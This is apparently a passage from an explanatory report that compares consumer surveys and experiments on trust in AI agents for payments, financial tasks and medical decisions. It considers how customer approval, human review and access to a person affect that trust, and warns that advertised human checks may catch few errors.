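Many of the surveys on agents and payments come from companies that sell payment services or fraud protection. In September, Visa (2026) reported that 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, while 61% would trust Visa to handle payments by agents. The Harris Poll had surveyed 2,065 people for the company in May, and about half of them answered about each brand. In *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, Visa's product chief, Forestell (2026), writes that trust "jumps to 61%" when Visa secures the transaction. The survey doesn't show such a jump, because people may have been comparing a new technology with a company they have used for years. Visa's announcement doesn't give the exact questions, so it is also unclear whether people imagined approving each payment.

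*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested. The figure was 65% among baby boomers and 34% among millennials. This is consistent with Visa's 23%, because someone may not quite trust AI with payments in general and still feel comfortable when they have asked for the purchase themselves.

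Answers to such questions can change a lot between surveys. Riskified, another fraud-prevention company, found in late 2025 that 70% of consumers were at least somewhat comfortable with agents buying things for them (Digital Transactions, 2026). In a later edition of the survey, 55% were uncomfortable (Russell, *Survey*). Opinion may have shifted, but a change in the questions or the sample could explain much of the difference.

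General trust in agents also doesn't reliably predict whether people will let them pay without their approval. The consulting company Accenture found that 74% of consumers trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend, but only one in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval (Hale, 2026, *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more*).

*Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), by the non-profit Consumer Reports, is more reliable. In autumn 2025, Consumer Reports asked a nationally representative sample of 4,073 US adults how comfortable they would be with an agent acting "without needing your approval each time". The share who were uncomfortable was lowest for switching to cheaper insurance or credit (56%) and highest for applying for a loan or credit card (74%). It was 64% for buying routine products.

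### How much the customer's own approval helps

Unlike Consumer Reports, Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked people about the same service with and without a requirement for their approval. For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the polling company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts in April 2026. Each person read about three versions of one financial service. In one, the AI made recommendations and the person took any action. In another, the AI acted but needed permission each time. In the third, it acted alone within rules the person had set. The table gives the share who would definitely or probably use each version.

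| Service | Recommends | Acts with permission | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Borrowing | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| All services | 36% | 30% | 20% |

Requiring permission raised the share of people willing to use an agent from 20% to 30%. It made the most difference for insurance, where people saw clear benefits in time and money, and the least for moving money between accounts. Approval may therefore reassure people mainly when they already want the service. Everyone read the versions in the same order, from least to most independent, which may have exaggerated the differences.

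Of the people, 56% said they wouldn't use the AI even if it asked permission each time. The most common barrier was distrust of what AI would do with their data, and approval doesn't remove that barrier.

Other surveys that mention approval also found limited enthusiasm. SecurityBrief UK reports that the payments company Ecommpay surveyed 1,750 people in five European countries, and only 13.9% wanted an agent to complete purchases with their approval. In the United States, 63% of respondents would let an agent compare credit offers but only 49% would let it apply, according to PYMNTS's *79% of Consumers Want AI Credit Agents to Explain Themselves* (2026). The underlying report, *Giving AI Credit*, which carries the logo of the payments company Thredd, says this reluctance applies "even with their approval".

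Among people who use AI in a merchant's app or website, 58% prefer to browse with it and then complete the purchase themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy*. An agent that only fills the cart would suit these customers.

People also choose approval much more often when it is offered as a survey option than they bring it up themselves. When Consumer Reports gave people a list of things that would make them more comfortable with financial agents, 45% picked being able to approve each action. Wheeler and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how AI should do everyday tasks. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of control, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. Many of those tasks, such as finding recipes, were less risky than a financial decision, and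 people who wanted no AI at all didn't get the question. Still, a shop shouldn't assume that 45% of its customers want to approve every step.

### What people say and what they do

Most people surveyed about financial agents have never used one, so their answers mainly describe how they imagine they would feel. In Consumer Reports' survey, only 1% said they had used one, and most of those who described their experience were referring to ordinary automation such as overdraft protection.

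In the FCA's survey, 20% of consumers said they would use AI that acts alone on their finances, but only 13% would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data. At least 7% would therefore use such a service but did not agree to the access it would probably need. Only roughly 2% of all consumers already use AI for a personal finance task and give it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software (14% of the about 16% who use AI for such a task).

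Among people who already use AI, 28% were willing to let it act alone, compared with 20% overall. Experience may reduce their worries, but people with fewer worries are also more likely to have tried AI. A company would learn more about whether its own customers need an approval step by offering both settings and seeing which one they keep.

Whether customers use agents to pay also depends on their bank, which may block the payment even if the customer is willing. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with credit card details that its customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

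### When the doctor has the final say

The best experiments that bear on customers served by a company's agent come from medicine. *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people resist medical AI partly because they think it will overlook what is unusual about them, which the paper calls "uniqueness neglect". *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports that when people in one experiment were offered a free stress diagnosis, 40% enrolled if a human clinician would make the diagnosis and 26% if a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same.

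The resistance disappeared in another of their experiments, in which AI only supported a human provider's decision. By analogy, the shop's customers might accept an agent that assesses their complaint as long as an employee decides on the refund.

However, people don't always prefer a human. Beckstead, in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined the data and found that people clearly preferred AI when they knew it had performed better than the human. The original researchers replied that they had only claimed a preference for humans when all else was equal. A company whose agent makes fewer mistakes than its staff might therefore win over some customers by publishing the error rates, if it has measured them properly.

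Later experiments suggest that a doctor's final say is less reassuring than earlier ones indicated. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine*, Chen and Cui gave 1,762 American adults descriptions of a doctor that differed only in the information about AI. People trusted the doctor less, and were less inclined to seek care, when the doctor used AI. Scores were lowest when the doctor used it "extensively". In *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, people trusted a diagnosis from a human doctor more than one from AI, even when a human was involved in the AI's diagnosis.

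In Consumer Reports' survey, 92% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that they wanted financial companies to tell them when AI is involved. But if customers react as Chen and Cui's participants did, a company that tells them may lose some of their trust. That isn't a good reason to hide the AI, since customers who find out later may trust the company even less.

How the doctor uses AI also seems to matter. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. The AI highlighted features in images of the eye and, in some versions, also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

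Among 489 people in the first experiment, average trust in the decision was 5.37 out of 7 when AI highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice fell less, from 5.62 to 5.42, and that difference could easily be due to chance. People may therefore trust a decision somewhat less and still be willing to follow it.

In a second experiment with 570 people, Schaffernak and colleagues also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. An AI diagnosis reduced trust when the doctor saw it along with the images, but not when the doctor had first assessed the images alone. Participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor. This is another reason to have people record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The shop could also tell customers that an employee works out the refund before seeing the agent's figure, if that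 is true.

These were imagined visits, and a patient worried about going blind may react differently from a customer who wants $80 back. Customers may even prefer AI for some jobs. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 259 people, who were slightly keener to buy athletic shoes when an AI rather than a human oversaw ethical standards in their manufacture (4.88 compared with 4.53 on average). The shop's customers might like an agent to apply the returns policy consistently and a person to decide on exceptions.

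Attitudes to automated lending also seem to depend on whether people have experienced it. Only 20% of the people Consumer Reports surveyed would be comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgages. But among those who knew they had received an automated credit decision, 37% felt positive about it and 34% negative. Many of those decisions were probably about smaller sums than a mortgage, and people who got the credit may have been happier with the process.

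### Getting through to a person

Customers say they want to be able to reach a person. Auth0's *Earn customer trust in the AI era* reports a 2025 survey of 6,750 consumers in several countries, in which 70% preferred to deal with a human and 16% preferred an AI agent. Auth0, which sells login and identity software, commissioned the survey with the data company Statista, according to Okta's *The trust deficit* (2025). Consumer Reports found milder dissatisfaction among people who had dealt with a financial company's chatbot. Of these, 42% were negative about it and 36% were positive.

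Three surveys asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, more trusting of it or more likely to use it for their money.

| What would help | Consumer Reports | SEON | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being able to reach a person | 47% | 50% | 22% |
| Being able to undo mistakes | 43% | 42% | Not asked |
| Nothing | 25% | 23% | 24% |

The FCA's figure for reaching a person is lower than SEON's partly because its respondents could choose only three items. The FCA's option also included being able to opt out, while SEON's was about support after something had gone wrong. About a quarter of people in each survey said nothing on the list would help, so no approval process is likely to win over everyone.

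Consumer Reports also offered the option of having another person review a decision before it was final, but only 32% chose it. More people wanted to be able to speak to someone who could override or stop the agent (47%), and more wanted a promise of full reimbursement for its mistakes (44%). This suggests that a shop that can afford one extra employee might reassure more customers by having that person answer the phone than approve refunds. The shop would still need a person to approve irreversible actions.

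Fewer customers may speak to a person than say they want to. In the FCA's survey, 42% ranked a preference for speaking to a human among their top three barriers to using AI for their finances. Yet among people who had used AI to help choose a financial product, only 13% to 21%, depending on the product, then spoke to someone at a provider or another financial organisation. Those who most wanted to speak to a human may never have tried AI, and so would be missing from the second figure. A shop should therefore measure how many customers ask for an employee before deciding how many employees it needs.

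Customers want an explanation about as much as they want human review. In Consumer Reports' survey, 48% of people would want a human to review the decision if an AI error affected them, and 47% would want a clear account of what went wrong. If they were refused a loan, 63% would want a list of all the factors and how much each one mattered if AI had made the decision, and 61% if people had. In *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, explaining the diagnosis improved people's opinion of the consultation, whether the consultation was with a doctor, an AI or both. The shop's agent can easily give a reason for each refusal, and the customer can use that reason when asking an employee to reconsider.

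### Promising a check that may not work

A company could win trust by promising human review even if the review catches very little, because customers can't see how carefully an employee reads a request. The people in Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments trusted a way of working that sounded careful. They couldn't judge the doctors' accuracy, because the stories didn't say what the AI had found or whether the doctor disagreed with it. In the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, real doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts.

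Many people assume they have protections they don't. In the FCA's survey, only 40% knew they would have no formal way to complain if they took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool and it went wrong. Of those who used AI for personal finance, 41% wrongly believed they could make a formal complaint, take the case to the financial ombudsman, or both.

The users who trust AI most may be the most at risk. Among people who use AI at least monthly, the FCA compared those who trusted it to admit when it doesn't know something or to avoid misleading them with those who didn't.

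| | Trusting users | Sceptical users |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to use AI that acts alone on their finances | 51% | 21% |
| Believe they could complain about bad AI advice | 39% | 18% |

The people most willing to let an agent act without their approval are therefore also more likely to expect someone to fix its mistakes afterwards. A notice that "a person checks every refund" could add to that false confidence. It would be literally true if an employee clicked "approve" each time, even if the employee caught only 5% of the wrong refunds.

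Before the shop advertises a human check, it should plant errors and measure how many its reviewers catch. A safer promise is that any customer who disagrees with a decision can reach an employee with the power to change it. Customers can test that promise, and the shop can track how long they wait and how often the employee changes the agent's decision.
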